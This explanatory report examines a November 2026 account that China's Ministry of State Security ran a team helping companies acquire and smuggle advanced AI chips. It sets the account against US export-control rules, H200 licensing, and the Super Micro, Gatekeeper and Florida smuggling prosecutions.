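# The Chinese Ministry of State Security team for acquiring and smuggling AI chips, as reported in November 2026

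## The ministry, the chips and the export controls

On 21 November 2026 The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence and security service, had spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain or smuggle advanced AI chips and gathering intelligence on the chip industry. Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes wrote the report, according to *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026). Serving and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe told them about a team inside the ministry that answers directly to the minister, Chen Yixin.

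### The Ministry of State Security

China's government set up the ministry in 1983 by merging the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department, which had run spying abroad, with the counter-intelligence branch of the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. The ministry still recruits agents and collects secrets in other countries, as the CIA does, and hunts spies and political threats at home, with powers of arrest that the CIA lacks. The counter-intelligence side of the FBI is the nearest American match for the ministry's domestic work, though the FBI is not tasked with protecting one party's hold on power.

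Each province and large city has its own state security department or bureau under the headquarters in Beijing. These offices also run operations abroad, and they were behind some of the best-documented cases of technology theft. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Jiangsu provincial department, posed as a member of a provincial science association and courted engineers at the American jet-engine maker GE Aviation. His target was a commercial product, a composite fan blade. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, and a US jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring to steal trade secrets.

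The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a company that the ministry approaches can hardly refuse. The November report instead describes the ministry helping companies that want chips.

Military intelligence is separate from the ministry. The People's Liberation Army has its own intelligence bureau and cyber force, which answer to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. The army and the ministry may want the same chips for different purposes. Proof that the ministry helped a company buy chips would not by itself show that the army used them.

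Chen Yixin became minister on 30 October 2022. Nagaland Post's *China's spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026), which carries the Indian news agency PTI's account of the Times report, also dates the appointment to late 2022. Chen rose through party posts rather than the intelligence service. He held posts in Zhejiang province, some of them while Xi Jinping was its party secretary, then ran the city of Wuhan, and from 2018 was secretary-general of the party commission that oversees the police, the courts and the security services. His predecessor as minister, Chen Wenqing, was promoted to head that commission.

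### What an AI chip does

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train or run it, a computer multiplies big tables of these numbers together. Each entry in the resulting table is a sum of products that can be calculated independently of the others, so a machine can work on thousands of entries at once. An ordinary processor has a few dozen powerful cores and handles long chains of varied instructions well. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that do the same few operations at the same time, and very fast memory to supply them with data.

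A rough calculation shows why developers need so many. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Meta used, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would need about 3,000 years to train the model. Meta used up to 16,000 chips, which cuts the time to about ten weeks. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so storing it alone requires more than ten chips. The chips must also exchange results constantly during training, and slow links between them leave expensive hardware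 idle.

Nvidia leads partly because its chips are fast and partly because it makes its own hardware for those links. Software matters at least as much. Since 2007 the company has offered CUDA, a set of programming tools for its chips, and much of the world's AI code is written for it. A Chinese developer who switches to a domestic chip such as Huawei's Ascend has to rework and retest that code. Chinese chipmakers also struggle to make the most advanced chips, partly because of the US controls.

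### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods to certain places or buyers. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls on commercial goods with military uses. In the summer of 2022 it restricted some AI chips through letters to individual companies, including Nvidia. On 7 October 2022 it replaced the letters with general rules.

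The bureau's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), set out new licence requirements. Exporters now needed a licence to send China high-performance chips, computers containing them, or goods destined for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to send equipment to Chinese factories making chips that met set technical thresholds, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. Americans could no longer support such factories without a licence. The rules on manufacturing equipment took effect at once, and the limits on chips on 21 October. For most applications the bureau adopted a "presumption of denial", which means that it refuses a licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it.

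The rules also covered some goods made outside the United States using American technology. Without that provision, the chip controls would have had little effect, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's processors.

Washington first gave military reasons for the controls. In the background section of *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve calculations in the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also named signals intelligence (intercepting other people's communications), electronic warfare, faster military decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Press accounts of the November 2026 report often describe the concern more briefly. 陳 (2026), in *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, mentions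 codebreaking and the design of new weapons. Codebreaking falls under signals intelligence, but the bureau put more emphasis on weapons.

Chen took over the ministry about three weeks after the rules came out, so the chip controls have been in force for Chen's whole term. The timing isn't evidence of why Xi chose Chen, since the appointment followed a party congress that reshuffled much of the leadership.

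The 2022 rule left a gap because it covered only chips that had a high score for arithmetic speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, at 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, scored 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, so the company could sell it to China without a licence. Nvidia later did the same with the H800, a version of the H100.

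A year later, the bureau closed the gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which the Federal Register published on 25 October 2023 and which took effect on 17 November. The rule dropped the link-speed condition, so a chip could be controlled for its arithmetic speed alone. A chip could also be controlled for its speed relative to its area, which made it harder to get round the limit with several small, dense chips. The new rule covered both the A800 and the H800.

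The bureau also began requiring a licence for sales to several dozen more countries, in part because chips could reach China through them. It presumed approval for most of these destinations, but presumed denial if the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China, even if the chips were going elsewhere. It added five "red flags", warning signs for exporters to look for in an order. The added countries did not include Singapore or Malaysia, both large hubs for electronics and data centres.

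Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits. Its score of about 2,370 was just below 2,400, the threshold for one of the lower tiers of control. It was far slower than an H100 at training, but its fast memory made it useful for running trained models.

These changes affect what "smuggling" can mean in the officials' account. Shipping A800s to Shanghai was legal in the summer of 2023 but broke US law by the end of that year, unless the seller had a licence. If the ministry's campaign had run for at least two years by November 2026, it was under way by November 2024, when Chinese companies could legally buy the H20 but had almost no legal way to import an H100 or anything faster. Help in "acquiring" chips could therefore cover legal purchases as well as illegal ones.

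### The H200, from approval to halt

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped AI chip exports to China, but three months later it told Nvidia that it could resume shipments of the H20, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that the government would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from its rival AMD in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It scores about 15,800 on the bureau's scale, nearly seven times as much as the H20.

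The bureau put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips scoring below 21,000, with memory speed also under a set limit, it replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. The conditions were heavy:

- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and that the total shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.
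- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave, though it may test a sample from each batch.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred users cannot get at the chips over a network.

The laboratory requirement means the chips must pass through the United States, where a 25% tariff applies on arrival. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips scored well above 21,000, so Chinese companies still had no realistic legal way to get the best hardware into China.

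Licences did not quickly lead to deliveries. Records that a House of Representatives committee released in November 2026 list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but label the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

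China's government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, caused part of the hold-up by setting up its own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and for Tencent arrived under those licences in August. Each company was understood to have a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

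Sales then picked up before stopping. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. She said Nvidia was "no longer shipping" them and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on AI chip sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

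It is unclear how many H200s Chinese companies have. Earlier in November Reuters reported that about 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter, which would come to $4,000 a chip, when an H200 normally costs tens of thousands. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in another quarter or had not yet booked them, or the count is too high. If the Reuters account is broadly right, a Shenzhen company that was short of H200s that autumn may have lacked Beijing's permission rather than Washington's.

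## What officials said about the team and when its work began

Buckley and Barnes wrote that Chen created the team and that it reports directly to him. They wrote that its assignment is to help with China's "counter-blockade" work. According to them, it helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips and collects intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains.

The sources for the individual claims are less clear than the sources for the story as a whole. Faisal credits the direct line to Chen to "multiple foreign officials". For the other four claims, Faisal gives only the general description of the officials, so readers can't tell whether one or several of them described the smuggling. *NYT*, an account by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, calls the sources officials of "the sector", which would suggest people in the chip industry. This is probably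 a slip, because Faisal, Nagaland Post, and 陳 and 范 (2026), in *中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈*, an article for Taiwan's Yam News, all describe them as serving and former security and intelligence officials.

The ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions about the campaign, according to Faisal. China has called the espionage allegations in the Nvidia scandal "pure fabrication", but that denial was about the businesswoman Alice Huang. None of the press accounts quotes a Chinese response about the team.

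### A team under the minister

Chinese ministries and party bodies often set up working groups to push through a single task, with staff borrowed from several departments. If Chen's team follows that pattern, it could be a handful of coordinators who call on other parts of the ministry, or a much larger office with its own officers abroad. Direct access to the minister would let even a small group ask the provincial departments for help without going through deputies. It would also make it harder for Chen to claim that subordinates acted on their own.

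The accounts differ slightly on who founded the team. Faisal, 范 and Anadolu Ajansı all credit Chen personally, while PTI reports that the ministry set up a working group "under its chief". The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) and Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) ran the same wire copy as Nagaland Post, so the three Indian papers count as one account. The difference matters for dating the team, though hardly for establishing who is in charge.

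Chinese officials call foreign restrictions on technology a "blockade," and counter-blockade work is whatever helps the country overcome them. Faisal writes that the team was to "help" this work, and Anadolu Ajansı writes that it was to support it, which implies that other bodies do most of it. Much of the work is legal and involves no spying, such as designing a domestic processor or finding a Japanese supplier to replace an American one, so the assignment alone doesn't show that anyone smuggled chips.

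It is less clear how far the party leadership directs the team. Nagaland Post describes the ministry's campaign as one part of Xi Jinping's broader drive for technological self-reliance. It then says the party's Central Science and Technology Commission, which Xi set up in 2023, coordinates "the effort", which most naturally means the broader drive. Faisal has almost the same sentence directly after a passage on the ministry's own mission, so there the commission seems to coordinate the campaign. 陳 says the commission coordinates technological development across ministries, companies and research institutes, and doesn't connect it to smuggling. The wording in Nagaland Post and 陳 suggests that the commission sets the goal, and Chen may have chosen the means. Faisal's wording would tie the smuggling much more closely to a body led by Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven men at the top of the party.

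### Acquiring chips and smuggling them

"Acquire" and "smuggle" appear side by side in most of the accounts, but the relation between them changes from one to the next.

| Account | What the ministry does about chips |
|---|---|
| Faisal | Helps companies "acquire and smuggle" advanced chips, which Washington has barred them from buying |
| Nagaland Post | Helps companies "acquire and smuggle" advanced chips into the country |
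| 陳 | Helps companies obtain "or even" smuggle advanced chips |
| 范 | Helps companies get past export restrictions and obtain controlled chips |
| Anadolu Ajansı | Aims to procure advanced chips and to bring those chips into China by illegal routes |

陳 treats smuggling as the extreme end of a range that could start with an ordinary purchase. Anadolu Ajansı treats buying and smuggling as two stages of one operation, in which someone buys the chips abroad, perhaps openly, and someone then moves them into China in breach of the controls. Faisal's opening sentence concerns chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy, so it covers few, if any, legal purchases. 范 refers to "controlled" chips, a wider category that includes chips shipped legally under licence.

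A Chinese company could have several legal reasons to want the ministry's help. It might have been looking for H20s or licensed H200s, or waiting for one of Beijing's own import licences, in which case the ministry could use its influence with the officials who grant them. A company could also rent computing time in a data centre abroad. Officers who knew which foreign suppliers had stock and would sell to a Chinese buyer could save a company months without breaking any law.

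An intelligence service is also unusually well placed to help with parts of smuggling. A smuggler needs a company outside China that looks to the seller like a genuine buyer, with an address, a bank account and a plausible use for the equipment. The smuggler also needs somebody to reship the goods and, ideally, a warning if foreign investigators start asking about the buyer. Intelligence officers set up such companies for their own purposes and know how to move money discreetly. Smuggling would normally involve these things, but no account reports that the team did any of them.

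Smuggling here mainly means breaking US law. A box of H100s that reaches Shenzhen without a US licence may clear Chinese customs with accurate papers and the duty paid, so the ministry could smuggle chips in this sense without breaking Chinese law. That may be why officials abroad and officials in Beijing could describe the same shipment so differently.

The claims that the team acquires chips and that it smuggles them would also need different evidence. An invoice showing that the ministry introduced a Chinese internet company to a seller of H20s would support the first claim but not the second. Confirming the smuggling would require evidence linking the ministry to chips that entered China without a required licence.

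### Intelligence on the chip industry

The team's other job is to collect intelligence on the semiconductor sector and its supply chains, but the accounts give no further detail about this work. An AI chip's supply chain runs through several countries. Nvidia, for example, designs the H100 in California. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and combines it with memory from South Korea. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, and distributors sell many of those to data centres.

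Information about this chain could help smugglers learn which distributors hold stock and how carefully each one checks its customers. It could help Chinese chip factories identify which foreign machines or chemicals they can't replace, and whether another country makes a substitute. It could also give officials in Beijing early notice of the next American rule. The accounts don't make clear whether the team serves all of these groups or gathers intelligence mainly to support the procurement.

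As with "acquire", not all of it is illegal. Company filings, customs statistics and trade fairs reveal a lot about who supplies whom. But paying an employee for a confidential customer list is illegal, as is stealing a chip design. Neither Faisal nor PTI mentions stolen designs, although readers may well assume them because a spy agency is involved.

Anadolu Ajansı says the team gathers intelligence on *Chinese companies'* supply chains, but this wording probably comes from compressing the sentence in translation. The agency's opening sentence gives the target as AI chips and their supply chains, and 范 specifies the global industry. Read literally, the wording would mean that the ministry was studying its own country's firms, which would be sensible if it wanted to find out where an American cut-off would hurt them most.

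Collecting intelligence on the chip industry and smuggling chips are separate jobs, and evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. An officer who recruits a source near a chip executive is collecting intelligence and may never be involved in a shipment. The allegations against Alice Huang touch on both jobs, since US officials say the ministry worked with her to spy on Jensen Huang and her company dealt in computing power from Nvidia chips. Those officials connect her with the ministry, but none of the accounts places her under Chen's team.

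### Details missing from the accounts

No account gives the team's official name, if it has one, its size, its budget or the name of the officer who runs it from day to day. The companies it helped are also unidentified, and might be large internet groups, chip designers, military contractors or small resellers. No account gives the number of chips that reached China with the team's help.

The accounts also don't describe a single operation from start to finish, and they give no seller, route or delivery date. 范 adds that published US indictments and press releases on chip smuggling do not name the ministry as a defendant or find that it directed a deal.

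The officials did not say how many chips were involved, so the campaign could be anything from a few hundred chips for a favoured laboratory to a large part of all the chips smuggled into China. They also named no companies, so nobody outside the governments concerned can look for matching purchases in corporate or customs records. The officials may have withheld these details to protect their sources, or they may not have had them. A foreign intelligence service could easily learn that a minister had set up a team without learning what the team had done.

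### When the campaign and the team began

Every account that gives a length for the campaign puts it at two years or more. The Times published its report on Saturday, 21 November 2026 (范 gives the 22nd, probably because it was already Sunday in Taiwan), so the campaign would have started by 21 November 2024 at the latest. If the officials were counting from their interviews, which must have taken place before publication, the latest possible start date is slightly earlier that autumn.

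"At least" means the work may have begun earlier. The date may be when foreign services first noticed the campaign rather than when Chen or anyone else ordered it. Some of the officials had already left their posts and can only vouch for what was known before they left.

A campaign that combines procurement and intelligence work may have no single start date. The export controls give a rough start for the procurement, since Chinese companies could simply order AI chips before the summer of 2022. The intelligence work could have started earlier, because the ministry's interest in the industry is older than the controls. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, alleging that they had worked with the ministry's Tianjin bureau and had broken into companies in fields that included computer processor technology.

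The team is harder to date than the campaign because no account gives its founding date. Chen became minister on 30 October 2022, so a team he created as minister can't be older than that. If it has led the campaign from the beginning, he must have created it between then and November 2024. Faisal and PTI both write that the team leads the effort, but it may not have done so from the start. Officers could have been helping companies for a year or more before Chen brought the work together in one team, in which case the team could date from 2025 or even 2026.

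Late 2022 remains the better estimate of the earliest date the team could have started, because the three accounts that name Chen as its founder are more specific than PTI's. PTI's wording also makes this date less certain, since a group that the ministry set up "under" Chen could have grown out of one he inherited.

The team's likely original purpose depends on when it was founded. A team founded in the spring of 2023, when the A800 and H800 were still legal to buy, would have had less reason to smuggle than one founded in the autumn of 2024. An early team might have begun with intelligence and moved into procurement later. Faisal writes that Chen "unveiled the expanded mission" in an article in April 2026, at least 16 months into the campaign, but it isn't clear what the mission had expanded from. 陳 also dates the change in the ministry's stated priorities to 2026. The secret work could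 still have started before either date.

Some headlines go beyond the officials' estimate. Ilie (2026) writes in *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, an article for the Romanian site HotNews, that China launched the operation "several years" before the Nvidia scandal, and Anadolu Ajansı's headline has "years". The scandal broke in late October 2026, when the Times first reported the allegations and other outlets repeated them, including the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN in *黃仁勳驚傳「遭中國間諜鎖定！」美女高管貼身刺探 川普一年前就知情*. By the officials' estimate, the campaign began no later than about 23 months before that. It may well have begun much earlier, but the officials did not say "several years".

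Those headlines also compare the campaign's timing with the day the scandal became public, but the events behind the scandal are older. SETN reports that President Trump had heard about the suspicions a year earlier, which puts them in the autumn of 2025 at the latest. The campaign came before the scandal became public, but it may have come after the ministry's alleged contact with Alice Huang.

### Business cover and unwitting assets

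Accounts of the Times report differ on who said that the ministry is comfortable using business cover for its operations and running people as assets without directly telling them whom they work for. Faisal writes that officials told the newspaper this. 陳 and Anadolu Ajansı attribute it to Alex Joske, an Australian researcher who studies Chinese intelligence, and Anadolu puts the part about unwitting assets in quotation marks.

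Joske is almost certainly the source. Two outlets writing in different languages name him, and one quotes him directly. Faisal's sentence is so close to that quotation that it is hard to believe an official said the same thing separately. Officials may have made the same point too, since it is common among people who follow the ministry, but the accounts include no second quotation to suggest that they did.

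Coming from Joske, the remark is an expert's generalisation about the ministry's habits. From an official with access to intelligence, it might have described how the chip campaign works. In Anadolu Ajansı's account, he also says that China sometimes uses front organisations and researchers to gather information on foreign AI technology, which is different from using a front company to ship chips. *עם סוכנות הביון ובלי ידיעת הסייענים*, on the Israeli news site Walla, goes further than either version. Its summary presents smuggling and the use of commercial companies as parts of the operation, and its headline adds the unwitting helpers.

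The wording also varies in strength. According to 陳, Joske said the ministry is good at using commercial cover and "sometimes" doesn't tell people whom they are working for. Faisal and Anadolu Ajansı report that the ministry has no qualms about it, without indicating how often it happens.

The ministry has used cover before, as when Xu Yanjun approached GE Aviation engineers. In the chip trade, a broker in Malaysia could fill orders for a seemingly ordinary trading company without ever learning that an intelligence officer was behind it. The broker's honest denial would then prove little. But the same is true of every broker, including the many who have nothing to do with the ministry, so the remark doesn't help distinguish them from brokers who unknowingly supply it.

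### Alex Joske's view of the ministry's priorities

Joske directs the security practice at Garnaut Global, a consultancy that advises on China, and wrote *Spies and Lies*, a 2022 book about the ministry's influence operations. Anadolu Ajansı quotes his view that Chen is signalling to the party leadership and to his own officers that the ministry has made AI competition with the United States a long-term, top priority.

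Joske is an outside expert interpreting a minister's public statements. In the accounts, he doesn't claim inside knowledge of the team, and his opinion depends little on whether the team exists.

Anadolu Ajansı mentions an essay in which Chen named two American AI models as examples of new cyber threats. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), Chen wrote it for the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. He presented the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what attackers can do, but he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. A journal like that reaches officials rather than the general public, which fits Joske's idea of a message to the party and the security services.

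Chen, however, listed six risks from AI, and the first was the danger to the country's political, institutional and ideological security, with hostile forces using generative AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. That is the ministry's traditional concern with protecting party rule, applied to a new technology. Faisal's description of the effort against Western technology barriers as "one of its central missions" may therefore be more accurate than "top priority".

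Chen also has his own reasons to send such signals. He came to the ministry from party administration, and Xi has made technological self-reliance a test of loyalty for the whole government. A minister in that position would want the leadership to see his ministry helping with chips, even if it brought in few.

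## Smuggling cases and remote access, 2024 to 2026

In three smuggling cases from the same years, American prosecutors have published details missing from the officials' account, such as routes and dates. The largest case involves servers worth about $2.5 billion. If the ministry's team was involved in such deals, the court papers may contain evidence of it.

### The Super Micro servers

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men who had worked with a US maker of AI servers, computers that each hold several AI chips, often eight. The company is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer of California. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded it and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer".

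The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that Liaw and Chang got executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for the company's own use. The manufacturer often assembled the machines in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer from there. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. False records presented the Southeast Asian company as the final user. Neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had a licence to send the servers to China.

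The $2.5 billion is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers between 2024 and 2025, but news reports often treat it as the value of what was smuggled. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), for example, gives it as the amount the men conspired to divert. The prosecutors' only figure for servers that reached China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. They say "massive quantities" went there over the whole scheme but give no total.

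An eight-chip server of this class costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $510 million would buy between 1,000 and 1,700 of them, or 8,000 to 14,000 chips. The upper figure is not far below the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. If the allegation is right, one group of brokers moved enough hardware in about a month to equip a serious AI developer.

Prosecutors allege that, with the real servers gone, the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, to show inspectors where the Southeast Asian company was supposed to be storing its purchases. The manufacturer's auditors looked at some of them in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were shown again when the Commerce Department inspected, and surveillance cameras had filmed Sun and another broker changing the labels beforehand. AsiaOne dates Sun's work on the replicas to December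 2025 and reports an allegation that he lied to the department's officer.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. Three were the conspiracies charged in the March indictment (to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States), and the fourth was obstruction of justice. Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Patel (2026) writes in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang was a fugitive when the case became public.

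On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier version and charges a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive. Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that the men diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company tied to the Nvidia scandal, and its customers. The case involves more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), and Shao, Liaw and Chang each face the same three conspiracy counts. The new charges connect the March case and the Megaspeed investigation,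 which 范 had described two weeks earlier as separate matters.

The department's March announcement mentioned brokers and "end customers in China" but did not identify any of the customers or name any part of the Chinese government. Its December announcement also opens in commercial terms, describing Shao and the others as acting for a company and its clients.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The Texas case that prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper involves loose chips, including H200s, rather than whole servers. Prosecutors announced it on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. The shipments were illegal when they took place, regardless of what exporters could later send under licence.

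Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. CyberScoop, citing the plea agreement, describes the whole sum as sales to Chinese businesses, but the department includes attempted exports and mentions "other destinations" besides mainland China and Hong Kong.

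Investigators in this case found that more than $50 million in wire transfers to Hsu and the company originated in China. According to the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025), Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in charge, told reporters that Hao Global was a shell with virtually no assets, and that the transfers came from companies and individuals "that tied back to China", including a Hong Kong logistics company. An intelligence service working under business cover would also pay through ordinary companies, so a trail that ends at a logistics firm neither rules out such a service nor points to one.

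Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Each allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and an AI company in China. Prosecutors accuse Gong of buying the chips through go-betweens and having workers relabel them under a made-up brand so they could be exported as generic computer parts. The charges against Yuan concern inspections of those chips and false information for the US authorities. The Chinese AI company is the closest thing to an identified end user in the case, but prosecutors did not publish its name.

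As of December 2025, Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026. Yuan and Gong were in custody awaiting further proceedings. KEDT found that many records in Hsu's case were still inaccessible on the day of the announcement. The department's account does not mention the ministry or any other Chinese state body.

### The Florida indictment

In a smaller case from November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand from September 2023 to November 2025. Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal and allegedly served as the front. Raymond's electronics business in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips.

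The four completed two exports, which sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Investigators stopped two more exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. More than $3.89 million in transfers from China allegedly paid for the scheme.

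Prosecutors wrote more about the Chinese state in this indictment than in the other cases. They wrote that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to use the technology for military modernisation, surveillance, and designing and testing weapons of mass destruction. They used this to explain why the export controls exist. They did not allege that a Chinese agency ordered the 400 chips, and the department named neither the ministry nor a military buyer in its announcement.

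According to Fortune (2025), Ho, Chen and Li allegedly began by finding potential customers in China who wanted Nvidia chips, then placed orders through Janford and another American company. That sounds like traders looking for buyers, whereas a procurement team in Beijing would more likely have come to them with an order. One of those customers could still have had official help without the Florida traders knowing.

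Federal agents had arrested all four by 20 November 2025, when the charges were unproven. Raymond had consulted for Corvex, which withdrew a job offer to him and told Fortune it had no part in the alleged exports.

### Why the charges may not mention the ministry

范 found on 23 November 2026 that the published US charges did not name the ministry. This was two days after the Times report and two weeks before the charges against Shao.

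The FBI's counterintelligence division worked on the Super Micro and Gatekeeper cases, and lawyers from the Justice Department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section are helping to prosecute all three. Their involvement does not necessarily mean that the cases involve spying. The Justice Department section routinely handles export cases, whether or not a spy is involved.

Prosecutors also had little need to look for a link to the ministry. To convict someone of conspiring to break the export rules, they have to prove that the person knowingly agreed to ship controlled goods without a licence, but not who the customer was acting for. If they wanted to name an intelligence service, they would need evidence they could show in court, and the best evidence might come from intercepted messages or informants that the government wants to protect. When they did name the ministry, as in the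 case against Xu Yanjun, the charge was about spying for it.

So the charges are weak evidence against a role for the ministry. Investigators in the Super Micro case had seen the defendants' encrypted messages, which covered quantities, delivery locations in China and ways of hiding the scheme. Jay Clayton, the US attorney who announced the case, said the defendants lied "to drive sales and generate revenues". Profit is enough to explain what prosecutors have described so far.

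The dates fit that reading too. AsiaOne reports that the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and the alleged Florida conspiracy began in September 2023. If the ministry's campaign began in the autumn of 2024, the latest possible start, both were about a year old by then. Chinese buyers could already get banned chips from private smugglers, and an officer who wanted to help a company might have needed only to introduce it to one.

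### Trade data and procurement records

Criminal cases cover only the smugglers investigators caught. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, tried to find others by combining Chinese government documents, trade data from Southeast Asia and corporate filings. It published the results on 9 September 2026.

It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in the trade data that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total. The average shipment was worth $268,000, somewhat less than the price of one eight-chip server. The servers that allegedly reached China in those few weeks of the Super Micro scheme were worth 38 times as much as all 50 shipments combined.

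Much of that gap probably comes from C4ADS's method, which counts only chips that the records mention explicitly. It misses a box of H100s with papers for generic computer parts, as in the Gatekeeper charges. C4ADS writes that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume. The 50 shipments help show which countries the chips pass through, but they are a poor guide to the total volume.

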